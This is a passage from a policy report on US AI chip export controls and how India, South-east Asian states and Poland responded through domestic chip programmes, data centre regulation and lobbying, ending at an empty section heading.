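The public programme is only part of the market. Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race* (2026), a report from a minor trade site, says that the Indian data centre company Yotta plans to install 95,000 Nvidia chips in Delhi. If these were GB300s, they would equal about 360,000 H100s, more than the framework would have allowed even an approved local company by 2027. Yotta may not carry out the plan, but it shows that the limits could have constrained large private projects.

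American cloud companies were the other large source of demand. A column in Business Standard argued that the framework would not harm Indian growth, because each big American firm could put 7 per cent of its chips in India, or 7,000 a year for a firm adding 100,000. The executive at the April meeting saw this limit as a threat to American companies that already had large Indian operations. Both could be right, since a limit that leaves room for a newcomer can still stop a company that has already built a lot in India from expanding.

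Takshashila was more concerned about the indirect effects. Many multinationals run engineering offices in India, and these might have been unable to get chips once the country reached its threshold. Companies might then have moved advanced work, and the engineers who do it, to top-tier countries. They might have done so even if India was not going to use up its quota soon, as long as managers thought it might.

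### The domestic chip programme

India launched its first semiconductor programme in December 2021, with 760 billion rupees for the India Semiconductor Mission, the agency that subsidises chip factories and design. On 15 July 2026, the Cabinet approved a second phase, Semicon 2.0, with a budget of 1.275 trillion rupees, or about $13.2 billion according to w.media's *India approves US$ 13.23 billion for Semicon 2.0 scheme* (2026). The second phase's budget is 68 per cent larger in rupees than the first's and also covers machinery, materials, research and training.

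The government has approved 12 manufacturing projects, with planned investment of 1.64 trillion rupees. Nine are for packaging chips, which means cutting up finished wafers, enclosing the chips and testing them. The other three are a silicon chip factory, a silicon carbide chip factory and a display plant. Three companies, Micron, Kaynes and CG Semi, had started commercial production by July 2026, all in packaging. The first silicon chip factory should open in 2028, according to Prokerala's *Centre approves 'Semicon 2.0' with Rs 1,27,500 crore outlay* (2026).

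India is starting with older chip technology. Its programme began with processes of 28 to 110 nanometres, where a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same space. Nvidia's H100 uses a 4-nanometre-class process, and the company last used 28 nanometres for its data centre chips in about 2015. The largest of those 28-nanometre chips had 8 billion transistors, against 80 billion in the H100. The Indian factories will make chips for cars, appliances and telecoms equipment. Another approved plant, in Surat, will package about a billion simple components a year for power electronics and similar uses, according to PMINDIA, the prime minister's website.

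Chip design in India is further ahead than manufacturing because a designer can hire a factory abroad. The government supports 24 design projects and has given 105 companies access to professional design software. By July 2026, Indian designers had sent 23 finished chip designs to factories, some with advanced processes, according to The Pioneer's *Finance Ministry panel clears Rs 1.25 lakh cr outlay for ISM 2.0* (2026). These counts do not separate AI processors from other chips.

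The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has promised an Indian graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, he said it would take three to five years, Storyboard18 reported. In February he said one option was to start from an open-source or licensed design, according to Daily Excelsior's *India may get own GPU in 3-5 years* (2025). Takshashila later gave the target as 2029.

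By January 2026 Vaishnaw was discussing "sovereign GPUs" with Nvidia, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw meets NVIDIA team on sovereign GPUs* (2026). They also discussed making Nvidia's DGX Spark in India. The DGX Spark is a compact machine for running AI models in places such as railways and ships, and it cannot replace a large cluster for training them.

An Indian GPU finished in 2029 would still need a foreign factory, unless its designers accepted a manufacturing process 14 years behind Nvidia's. BIS could therefore restrict the Indian chip much as it restricts Nvidia's chips. Takshashila, which wants India to develop some domestic capacity, thought rapid progress without foreign help was "highly unlikely".

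### What began before the ranking

Much of this was under way before January 2025.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | First semiconductor programme |
| 2023 | Chip partnerships with the United States, the European Union and Japan |
| March 2024 | IndiaAI Mission, with a target of 10,000 AI chips |
| 13 January 2025 | BIS announces the framework and puts India in the middle tier |
| Late January 2025 | Vaishnaw sets a target date for an Indian GPU; the government announces more than 18,000 AI chips and invites proposals for Indian models |
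| 13 May 2025 | BIS abandons the framework |
| January 2026 | Talks with Nvidia on "sovereign GPUs" |
| July 2026 | Semicon 2.0 |

India's first semiconductor programme predates even the October 2022 controls on China. A government working group had also recommended a cluster of 25,000 chips, according to IndBiz's *Govt considering proposal to set up 25K GPUs*. India's supercomputer Airawat had 640 chips at the time. The increase from 10,000 to 18,000 chips came within three weeks of the ranking, but suppliers must have prepared most of their bids before it.

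The GPU target and the call for Indian models are more plausibly responses to Washington. Takshashila said that Vaishnaw's target "could be seen as a response" to American attempts to control the technology. However, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in the same month, which persuaded many governments that a capable model could be built cheaply. Vaishnaw spoke within days of both the US chip rule and R1's release, so the timing does not show which he was responding to.

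The reasons officials gave do not settle whether the US rules influenced India's choices either. Vaishnaw said India needed its own language models for technological sovereignty and to avoid cultural bias, Storyboard18 reported. The India Semiconductor Mission says its factory subsidies are meant to make the country "self-reliant" and part of global electronics production. Neither mentions the American ranking or a refusal to sell chips. The talk of sovereignty could still reflect a fear of being cut off, which a minister hoping for Nvidia's help may not want to state openly.

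The size of Semicon 2.0 is also weak evidence that India was reacting to the ranking. India approved it 14 months after the threat had gone, and almost all the first-phase factories make or package chips that Washington has never tried to ration. The PARAM programme of 1988 was much closer in time and purpose to the refusal that preceded it. The 2025 ranking probably added urgency to the GPU plan and gave its supporters an argument, but it did not start India's chip industry.

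### Bargaining with Washington

Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Trump at the White House on 13 February 2025, a month after the ranking. They launched an initiative called TRUST and promised a joint plan to speed up AI infrastructure, including more American-made equipment in India and help with finance and power. The commitment did not specify a number of chips or change India's tier.

The Indian and American participants at the April meeting asked for caps that reflected a country's population, AI use and "friendliness" to the United States, and for simpler paperwork for companies that already had safeguards. Neither change would have ended the ranking of countries, and the first would probably have raised India's cap. Chaudhuri and Mohanty considered the framework's purpose sound, but they report general agreement that Washington should revise the rules in light of TRUST.

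BIS dropped the framework a month later. It gave reasons that applied to dozens of countries, and Nvidia and Oracle had lobbied hard against the rule, so India cannot claim much of the credit.

The Carnegie Endowment had suggested that Washington might demand lower trade barriers, less Russian oil, and action against chip smuggling and arms control violations in return for a larger Indian allocation. When the United States pressed India over Russian oil in August 2025, it no longer had a chip limit to trade away, and it used an extra 25 per cent tariff. In February 2026 the two governments announced the outline of an interim trade deal, in which they said they would increase trade in GPUs and other data centre goods but gave no quantities or licensing terms.

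India joined Pax Silica in the same month, and slides published by PIB, the government's press office, list it among India's semiconductor partnerships. Membership does not affect licence requirements, as Singapore's experience in November showed.

The US government also used India's AI Impact Summit that February to present its export programme. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced a National Champions Initiative, which would include other countries' AI companies in American export packages, according to MeriTalk. He also announced loans and other finance for buyers, a new World Bank fund and up to 5,000 American volunteers over five years to help countries use AI. He said no country would have to choose between buying American technology and developing its own.

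The offer was friendlier than the previous year's ranking, but Washington made it to partner countries in general, and it contained no chip terms for India. India has received few measurable benefits compared with the Gulf states, though it began with the right to buy chips without US permission, which they lacked.

### A weak Chinese alternative

India would have found it hard to threaten to buy from China. Relations between the two countries from 2020 to 2024 were the worst in decades, though they have since improved. Indian telecoms operators have to buy from vendors the government trusts, and participants at the April meeting recommended the same screening for power grid equipment. The IndiaAI suppliers named by Business Standard (Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google) are all American.

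Chinese chips were also slower. Takshashila put Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. BIS had also warned that using Ascend chips could break US law. Sahu and Rao expected the framework to make a later switch to Chinese chips even less likely, because Indian companies that built data centres under its conditions would become tied to American hardware and software. They saw one drawback to giving up Chinese suppliers, which is that other Indian industries still depend on them.

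In terms of the earlier worked example, India's AI ties with China are worth little, so it loses little by aligning with the US on chips. That makes it a poor test of whether rankings push countries towards Huawei. India hedges with Russia, which sells it oil and weapons but has no AI chips to offer. Those ties still matter for India's rank. Sahu and Rao warned that re-exports of chips to Russia through Indian companies could lead to tighter limits, and Hsiao, writing for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, discussed the January 2025 controls alongside India's continuing ties with Russia.

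### Outside the November 2026 list

BIS did not include India among the five countries it listed in November 2026. Indian companies can still buy AI chips for local customers without a licence, and Indian chip designers can still use the routes to foreign factories that BIS closed to designers in listed countries. But the Carnegie Endowment had named India as a place where smuggling might move next, and C4ADS had already traced some shipments through it. The Commerce Secretary could add India to the list without a new round of negotiations.

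India's response to its idle chips could raise that risk. In October 2026 officials told Business Standard that the government would probably encourage IndiaAI suppliers to rent spare capacity at commercial rates "to anyone globally". A month later BIS began to require licences for data centres that provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than about 760 H100-equivalents, which is 4 per cent of the chips from the first IndiaAI round. There is no sign that Chinese developers are renting in India on that scale, and the Indian government has its own reasons to keep them out. But suppliers that expected to sell worldwide will now have to find out who owns their customers.

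## Case evidence from Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia lost their free access to AI chips on 19 November 2026, when the new BIS rule took effect. By early December, their governments and companies had worked under a licence requirement for only about two weeks. Their actions in 2025, when they could still buy freely, are at least as informative.

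Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia had all benefited from dealing with both the United States and China. American and Chinese companies pledged billions of dollars for data centres in the region. Part of the attraction was that data centres there could use American chips to meet Chinese demand, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

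### What Malaysia had at stake

In 2021 Malaysia approved 1.25 billion ringgit of data centre investment, 0.4 per cent of all the investment it approved that year. In the first half of 2026 it approved 95.8 billion ringgit, 43.9 per cent of the total, according to Teoh. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) reports that data centre approvals since 2021 had by then reached 385.7 billion ringgit, about $92 billion.

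*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit of investment across 86 data centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the first-half total leaves 27.7 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of about 48 billion in each of the previous two quarters. A single large project can account for much of a quarter's total, so the drop may mean little. But if approvals were slowing, they began to slow before BIS released its rule and before the Nvidia scandal.

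Only 55 of the 117 approved data centres were operating in November, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*. Together, the 117 could draw about 23,500 megawatts, compared with the industry's present capacity of about 1,400. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators had signed up for large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients. He thought up to half of the signed future capacity in South-east Asia "may not happen" because of the American rule. Some of that capacity might not have been built even without the rule.

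Nobody publishes figures on how much of the region's capacity serves Chinese companies. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's does. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimated that 32 per cent of working capacity in the four countries had Chinese owners or tenants, or 63 per cent if every unidentified tenant was Chinese. She put Malaysia and Thailand above 45 per cent each. Her estimates overstate the business that BIS now controls because they count owners as well as tenants and include ordinary servers.

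The trade matters to China too. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate that computing power rented abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026, and says two thirds of that comes from South-east Asia. On those figures, the region would supply about 15 per cent of all the computing power Chinese companies use.

Figures for foreign investment by country are a poor guide to who uses the chips. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each. These sums appear to cover all industries. Singaporean investors can also serve Chinese customers. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Singapore's Megaspeed, reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate.

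Local banks carry a good part of the risk. Since 2023, data centre owners in South-east Asia have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans, in which several banks share the lending. Banks from the region provided 31 per cent, European banks 19 per cent and Chinese banks 12 per cent.

### Malaysia before the listing

The 2025 framework would have constrained Malaysia, unlike most of the middle tier. An H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so Malaysia's allocation of 50,000 would have filled about 75 megawatts, a twentieth of the country's present data centre capacity. Foreign cloud companies and approved local ones could have added far more, but a local company could qualify only by ending its reliance on Chinese AI chips. That condition was awkward for a government whose former trade minister described neutrality as access to both Nvidia and Huawei.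 BIS abandoned the framework before Malaysia had to decide.

Malaysia then tightened its own rules without being ranked. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for American AI chips leaving the country, following allegations earlier that year that smugglers were moving chips through it. It still does not require a licence to import the chips or make data centres disclose their end users. The permit rule therefore addressed smuggling but not chip rental, which was also BIS's approach at the time.

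Nvidia has covered part of the gap by contract. It asks its cloud partners in Malaysia, including YTL, for some information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. This cap is close to the industry's estimate of the Chinese share of Malaysia's data centre capacity, though that estimate covers all data centres, not just those of Nvidia's partners.

Trump signed trade agreements with Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysian companies committed to buying about $150 billion of American semiconductors, aerospace goods and data centre equipment over five years, according to the law firm Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach To AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* (2025). Malaysia also agreed not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals to the United States, and received lower tariffs. Mintz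 says the United States more broadly aims to align South-east Asian countries with US-defined export controls, but lists no promise of chip access in return.

Thirteen months later BIS put Malaysia and Thailand on its list of risky destinations. By then Malaysia had introduced export permits, promised to buy American data centre equipment and seized servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport. BIS may have judged these steps inadequate, and Megaspeed gave it a reason to. But the outcome is discouraging for other governments, because Malaysia took the kind of steps Washington says it wants and was still ranked lower.

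Vietnam signed a trade agreement on the same day, but its exporters and data centres had already faced the licence requirement for almost two years because Vietnam was in group D:1. The agreement did not remove the requirement.

### Shares, loans and a change of tone

Markets began to react before BIS announced the rule. YTL Power, the company that holds YTL's data centre business, lost an eighth of its value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, in the week of 10 November, as investors tried to work out how much it depended on Megaspeed. On 13 November, three days before the announcement, bankers expected the stalled financing deals to stay on hold for up to six months, until Washington made its intentions clear.

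On 17 November shares in two smaller data centre companies, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each fell by more than 19 per cent at their lowest point of the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Given the timing, the rule probably caused this fall, while the earlier one was a reaction to the scandal and to fears of how Washington would respond.

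The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that Malaysia's data centre industry already faced questions about its financing and returns. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market" but had become more selective, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding.

On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because Malaysia had no credible evidence and no formal request from abroad. Three days later his ministry denied that it had cleared the company. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), although Johari said he had not yet received evidence that any tenant had re-exported chips.

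Johari also told data centre operators that they should comply with the American rule, and argued that it would give investors "clear direction". But on the same day, according to Bernama's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026), he said Malaysia was asking American officials to explain the licensing requirements and the provision of services to third parties. He planned to notify all 117 approved projects once Washington had set out its requirements.

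After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the ministry had Malaysia's investment agency advise data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. The advice goes further than the blacklist, which restricts the supply of American goods and technology. Malaysia gives up little business by issuing it, since it affects seven companies and leaves every other Chinese customer in place.

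### What Anwar accepted and what he refused

On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament what he had said to Trump, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and US trade representative Jamieson Greer. The Straits Times summarised his position as accepting the US chip export rule for American companies and rejecting similar limits on others, but his actual words do not fit the November rule very well.

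Anwar said that under the American condition, chips US companies make in Malaysia "cannot be exported to other countries except the US". The November rule contains no such condition. It covers AI chips shipped to Malaysia, most of them made in Taiwan, and exempts American companies from the new licence requirement.

He may have been speaking loosely about re-exports, since an American company that brings AI chips into Malaysia cannot freely send them on to China, or he may have been describing a separate demand from trade talks. Several details suggest he meant the trade talks. He named Greer, whose office does not issue export licences, called the condition "subject to the existing agreements", and compared it to a Saudi investor who wants Malaysian oil processed in Saudi Arabia. Taken literally, the condition would be severe, because American companies package and test chips in Malaysia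 for customers around the world.

Anwar's refusal also fits the rule poorly. He said he would not agree to a ban on Chinese companies investing in Malaysia and producing chips for their own markets. BIS has not banned that, though its controls on advanced chip factories would hinder production of the most powerful designs. It has restricted renting American chips to Chinese companies on any scale, a business that fills a large part of Malaysia's data centres. Anwar did not address that restriction in his answer.

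So Anwar's statement is weak evidence of either alignment or defiance, because Malaysian data centres could comply fully with the November rule without crossing the line he drew. Johari's instruction to comply is a better guide to policy for now. Anwar's speech does show that he was most anxious to protect the semiconductor and electronics industries. He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance them, and he mentioned Nvidia and a $15 billion Google project as investments worth keeping.

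### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Singapore has less to lose from limits on installing chips than its sales figures suggest. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) cites 2025 figures in which Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its global revenue to Singapore. Only 1 per cent of the chips are used there. Most of the rest never enter the country, because companies place orders through Singapore for delivery elsewhere. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong expected the rules to have some effect on that trade and said Singapore could manage it. He was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres use.

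Singapore's enforcement also began well before the listing. In February 2025 the police and customs began investigating whether several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations when buying servers. They gave Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former managing director, a stern warning for providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning. In November 2026 the Singapore authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States during the investigation. If that is right, Singapore's enforcement looks slow partly because the two governments failed to cooperate.

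Singapore approached BIS, the agency in charge of the rule, almost at once. On 17 November its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the American under secretary who oversees the agency. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued "trusted access". Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that Teo wanted this access for legitimate businesses. It sounds like the treatment BIS gave named companies in the UAE in July, though neither Singapore nor the US has said so. Malaysia's published contacts were with the US embassy, US trade officials and Trump.

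Thai officials were the most relaxed. The central bank expected a limited effect if Thai businesses could meet the American requirements and explain their investments (Reuters, *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs*, 2026). The Board of Investment said approved projects were transparent and that the main digital investors were American (bangkokbiznews, *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ*, 2026). The commerce ministry, which planned to ask Washington about criteria and exemptions, stressed that BIS had not banned imports and said that only 0.7 per cent of Thailand's chip imports come from the United States, according to bangkokbiznews.

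That last figure is not very reassuring, because counting imports by country of shipment misses nearly everything the rule controls. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, and a server assembled there and shipped to Bangkok still needs an American licence.

The Board of Investment's description of its investors also leaves out a large Chinese one. In May 2026 the board approved a $25 billion data storage and processing project in and around Bangkok by TikTok, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance (Thailand Business News' *Thai Board of Investment (BOI) approves TikTok’s $25 billion investment* (2026)). In December, bangkokbiznews reported that the Thailand Development Research Institute, a policy institute, said the rule put 750 billion baht of data centre projects under pressure, and that the institute sorted the risks partly by how close a project is to Chinese companies. TikTok's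 project is itself worth about 750 billion baht, so the institute may have counted a different set of projects.

The rule's effect on TikTok depends on how the chips are used and who owns them. If TikTok rents them to recommend videos, the exception for recommender systems should cover it. If ByteDance trains language models on them, the data centre needs a licence above about 760 H100-equivalents. If a ByteDance subsidiary owns the chips, it has needed a licence since 2023.

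| Country | Dependence on Chinese customers | Steps before November 2026 | Steps since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | About half of capacity, by industry estimates | Permits for American AI chips leaving the country | Told operators to comply and to shut out seven blacklisted companies; asked Washington to clarify |
| Singapore | Uncertain; few chips used locally | Police and customs investigation; joint inspection with BIS | Offered to help with American checks; opened talks on trusted access |
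| Thailand | Over 45 per cent of capacity linked to China | Approved TikTok's project | Reassured investors; planned to ask Washington about criteria and exemptions |

Indonesia is the hardest of the four to assess. Garcia Herrero includes it in her regional estimate but gives no separate figure. If she used the same assumptions throughout, Singapore and Indonesia together must be below the regional 32 per cent, because Malaysia and Thailand are above 45 per cent. One of the seven blacklisted companies, PT Megaspeed International, is Indonesian, although BIS had listed it under Malaysia. The Malaysian ministry pointed out that the company neither runs a data centre in Malaysia nor rents space in one.

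Brazil, the only listed country outside the region, will be a useful comparison because it faces the same licence requirement but has no Megaspeed company.

A country's dependence on Chinese tenants does not closely match how cooperative its government has been. Singapore, which had done the most to enforce its laws, also offered the most help. Malaysia was more exposed, and it both complied and protested. Thailand is about as exposed as Malaysia on Garcia Herrero's figures but has protested far less. Thai officials may not see the exposure, or may want to avoid saying anything that would frighten investors.

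### Whether the exemption favours American cloud companies

The rule exempts buyers with American headquarters. A Thai industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) therefore expected Amazon, Microsoft and Google to face the least disruption, and thought companies that wanted assured access to the newest chips might switch to them. Thai and other non-American operators would pay for licences and for systems to check who owns their customers. Chinese cloud companies might turn to Chinese chips.

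The shift could be quick because most of the region's data-centre capacity is leased. Garcia Herrero found that companies there own only 16 per cent of the capacity they use, against 48 per cent in the United States. The other 84 per cent is colocation, in which a landlord provides the building, power and cooling and the tenant installs its own servers. A landlord in Johor that loses a Chinese tenant can keep its rental income by leasing the hall to Microsoft, which needs no licence for its chips. By contrast, a Malaysian company that wants to own the chips and sell computing power itself, as YTL does, is at a disadvantage.

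Data centre ownership could also change. American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest data centre operators, and according to Garcia Herrero all four are considering sales. The two largest operators with Chinese ties, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35 per cent of the capacity of the top ten and depend mainly on ByteDance. They do not qualify for the exemption, and they would lose their main tenants unless the licences are granted.

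Yet Trump has also threatened to keep American companies from building abroad. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm cited by Xinhua, estimates that about 36 per cent of the big American cloud companies' overseas capacity could move to the United States. The rest has to stay near its users, or faces regulatory limits or power shortages at home. On that basis, Kenanga thinks about 10 per cent of Malaysia's planned capacity is at risk. This implies that American cloud companies account for roughly 28 per cent of the planned capacity, a large share but well short of what they would need to replace the Chinese half of the market.

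If Washington carries out only the chip rule, Malaysia and Thailand are likely to become more dependent on American cloud companies, at least for the most advanced computing. If it also restricts building abroad, they could lose Chinese customers without gaining American ones. Kenanga does not expect the effects to become clear until 2027.

### Two weeks of reactions

Almost everything these governments and companies have done since 16 November is easy to undo. Share prices can recover. Banks that paused loans said they were waiting for clarity, and Malaysia's advice about seven companies is not a law. Thailand and Singapore have mostly held meetings. Thailand Business News' *Southeast Asia's AI Data Centre Boom Faces Nvidia Supply Disruptions* (2026) reported disruption to server shipments within days of the rule, but this was largely Nvidia's decision, and Nvidia can reverse it.

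Governments have good reasons to wait, because those that change their laws in December might prepare for the wrong rule. The trade truce between the United States and China ends on 10 January 2027, and Garcia Herrero thinks the future of the rule depends on talks between the two countries. BIS is still taking comments, and operators with large Chinese customers have until mid-February to get a licence. Members of Congress also want to add export controls to the annual defence bill.

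Malaysia's export permits are a better sign of lasting policy than anything it has done since the listing. They have been in force for more than a year, and customs officers stopped two shipments of servers in 2026. The natural next step would be a law requiring data centres to identify their end users, which would be costly for operators with Chinese tenants. Malaysia had not imposed this requirement by early December.

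Changes that private companies make in response to the rule may outlast it. Once a Thai or Malaysian operator has hired compliance staff and built a system to trace the owners of its customers, it has little reason to scrap them. A lease that a Chinese tenant gives up is hard to restore if an American company has moved in. Garcia Herrero suggests tracking cancelled leases, licence approvals for Chinese tenants, Malaysia's server imports and the price of renting chips.

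## Case evidence from Poland and its neighbours

Poland, like India, spent the first four months of 2025 in the middle tier of a framework that BIS never enforced. But Poland is a NATO member that hosts American troops, and it shares the EU single market with ten countries that BIS ranked above it.

### Ten members in, seventeen out

The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17 EU members outside the top tier. These are the 13 countries that joined the EU in 2004 or later (including Poland, Czechia, Hungary, Romania and the Baltic states) and four older members: Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal.

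The line between the top and middle tiers ran roughly between western and eastern Europe, but the exceptions make it hard to explain. Portugal, a founding member of NATO, was left out of the top tier, while Ireland, which has never joined the alliance, was included. Switzerland, outside both the EU and NATO, had been among the neutral countries that Washington rewarded most for cooperating with CoCom, but BIS put it in the middle tier too. Sources cited by Hsiao guessed that some leaders' pro-Russian views had counted against their countries, or that Washington feared some members could act as go-betweens for non-allied states. The first guess cannot apply to Poland or the Baltic states, and neither seems a likely reason for leaving out Portugal.

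The Parliament counted Cyprus with the other 16, but Cyprus is in Country Group D:5, the arms-embargo list. BIS kept its existing strict rules for that group instead of giving its members an allocation. Read literally, the framework put an EU member in the bottom tier with China. The November 2026 rule again requires licences for D:5 countries, so Cypriot buyers may still need them unless another BIS list exempts Cyprus.

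### One market under two rules

Under EU law, goods on sale in one member state can generally be sold in the others. The framework would have restricted this for AI chips by requiring top-tier buyers to promise not to pass them outside the tier. A German company could have resold its used H100s to a Dutch company, but not freely to a Polish company or even to a Polish company's subsidiary in Berlin.

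The limit on renting computing power to outsiders for training the largest models could also have affected research. European researchers share publicly funded supercomputers across borders, and *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (Science|Business, 2025) reported fears that the controls could derail plans to train AI models on these machines. The effect would have been small at first, because no existing model was large enough to fall under the limit.

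The single market would have let a bank in Warsaw rent ordinary computing power from Frankfurt, so the bank would hardly have noticed a shortage in Poland caused by the limits. But an investor who could serve the bank equally well from either city would have had a reason to build in Frankfurt. The day after the announcement, Polish diplomats warned the US embassy that the ranking could make their country less attractive to investors.

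### Four months of protest

The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the framework. In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the commissioners for technology and trade called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Virkkunen also told US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo by phone that discriminating between member states was incompatible with the single market. However, single market rules bind EU governments, and Washington had no obligation to follow them.

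Poland left the most detailed record of its lobbying, in a letter from Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital affairs minister, answering questions from a member of parliament. Standerski (2025) wrote that his ministry knew of no consultation with Poland before the announcement. When Polish diplomats asked the US embassy why Poland was not in the top tier, the Americans could not say. On 16 January a State Department envoy suggested that Washington might review the decision but gave no details.

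Poland also held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments meet, and used it to make its grievance a European issue. On 28 January the presidency adopted a text warning that the ranking undermined the digital single market, and it encouraged the Commission to negotiate for all 27 members. Governments sent their positions to Brussels on 6 February, and the European Parliament debated the issue on 11 February.

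The language used within Poland was stronger. President Andrzej Duda regretted that Washington had not counted Poland among its most trusted allies, and the founder of the AI company Synerise wrote that the decision "may be the greatest allied betrayal since World War II" (Small Wars Journal, *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance*, 2025). The Baltic foreign ministers issued a joint statement of concern. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, complained that the US had put some of NATO's biggest contributors on "list number 2" (The Baltic Times, *Estonian PM says US move to divide Europe in two 'unfortunate'*, 2025). Lithuania's economy minister asked what his country had done wrong to lose Washington's trust (Deveikis, *Will Lithuania be affected by US chip export controls?*, 2025).

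Polish ministers then took the matter to the Trump administration. Deputy Prime Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski raised the caps with Vice President JD Vance in Paris in February, and in March Standerski said Poland had "a big chance" of moving to the top tier, according to a Reuters report carried by Froggyweb. Microsoft lobbied for Poland, Switzerland, Greece and several other countries. When BIS dropped the framework in May, during Poland's presidential election campaign, the government and the opposition candidate Karol Nawrocki both claimed credit. Polish Radio's *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025) quotes its Washington correspondent as saying that Nawrocki's meeting with Trump had nothing to do with the decision.

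The government's claim is more plausible, since BIS cited damage to relations with "second-tier" countries as one of its reasons. But the EU and American chip companies had been pressing for the same result, and nobody can separate their influence from Poland's.

### What governments offered to change

Poland disputed its rank but offered to change little in return for a better one. The member of parliament had asked whether the digital ministry had prepared controls that it could show Washington as a guarantee. In his reply, Standerski mentioned only legal analysis and further talks. Another member asked whether Poland ranked low because it had failed to pass a cybersecurity law that would exclude high-risk suppliers, a term that in Europe usually means Huawei and ZTE. Standerski (2025) listed Poland's cybersecurity agencies and spending but did not say whether the missing law had affected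 the rank.

A government might be expected to behave this way when the country ranking it gives no reasons and offers no way to move up. Poland had accepted conditions before, when it built export controls to get off the CoCom list, but CoCom had specified the controls it required.

Latvia came closer to aligning its conduct. In May 2025 the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) said that the United States intended to restrict exports of Nvidia chips to the EU to prevent their re-export, and that EU members had worked together to strengthen their own export controls and promote transatlantic trust. It said they had added AI, quantum and semiconductor technologies to their control list and had all signed a political declaration.

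Latvia's explanation is the clearest case of an official citing the American limits as a reason for a policy. It does not show that the limits caused the policy, because EU members and their partners had been encouraging such additions since 2022, and Latvia had its own reason to keep the technology from Russia. The Latvian cabinet also took up the matter on 20 May, a week after BIS had abandoned the framework, so Latvia went ahead after the threat had gone.

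### Status and supply

Almost nobody in the region expected to run short of chips soon. Standerski said in January that Poland was using less than 10 per cent of its new limit, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025). Lithuania's largest importer of Nvidia processors told Deveikis that the restrictions would not affect his company, which had a turnover of about €3 million in 2024.

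The importer did see why Washington might worry. He said that about once a week someone asked him for 100 AI chips at €25,000 each, an order worth €2.5 million, or nearly as much as his company's yearly turnover. He treated these requests with caution because he had promised Nvidia to check his buyers. The requests suggest that smugglers were at least testing Lithuania as a route, but they do not show that any chips got through.

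Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, described the government's motive after the framework was scrapped. He called the affair a "storm in a teacup", since the quota had been five times what Poland needed, "but we were annoyed there were some categories and groups" (PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*).

Poland is therefore good evidence that a low rank can offend an ally even when the limits have not yet harmed it, but poor evidence of how an ally copes with scarcity. However, Sikorski had a reason to play the matter down once he had won, and Standerski had worried about more than status, pointing out that public bodies could not plan purchases over several years under country rankings that the next administration might change.

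Poland's later plans support his view. It is now bidding to host a computing centre with the capacity of at least 25,000 AI chips at first and 75,000 later, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland enters race to host EU-backed AI gigafactory* (2026). Even if those chips were no better than H100s, the finished centre would need one and a half times Poland's allocation for 2025 to 2027. If they matched the GB300, it would need nearly six times as much. An approved local company could have built such a centre under its own, larger quota, but only with Washington's consent.

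### Why China was a weak fallback

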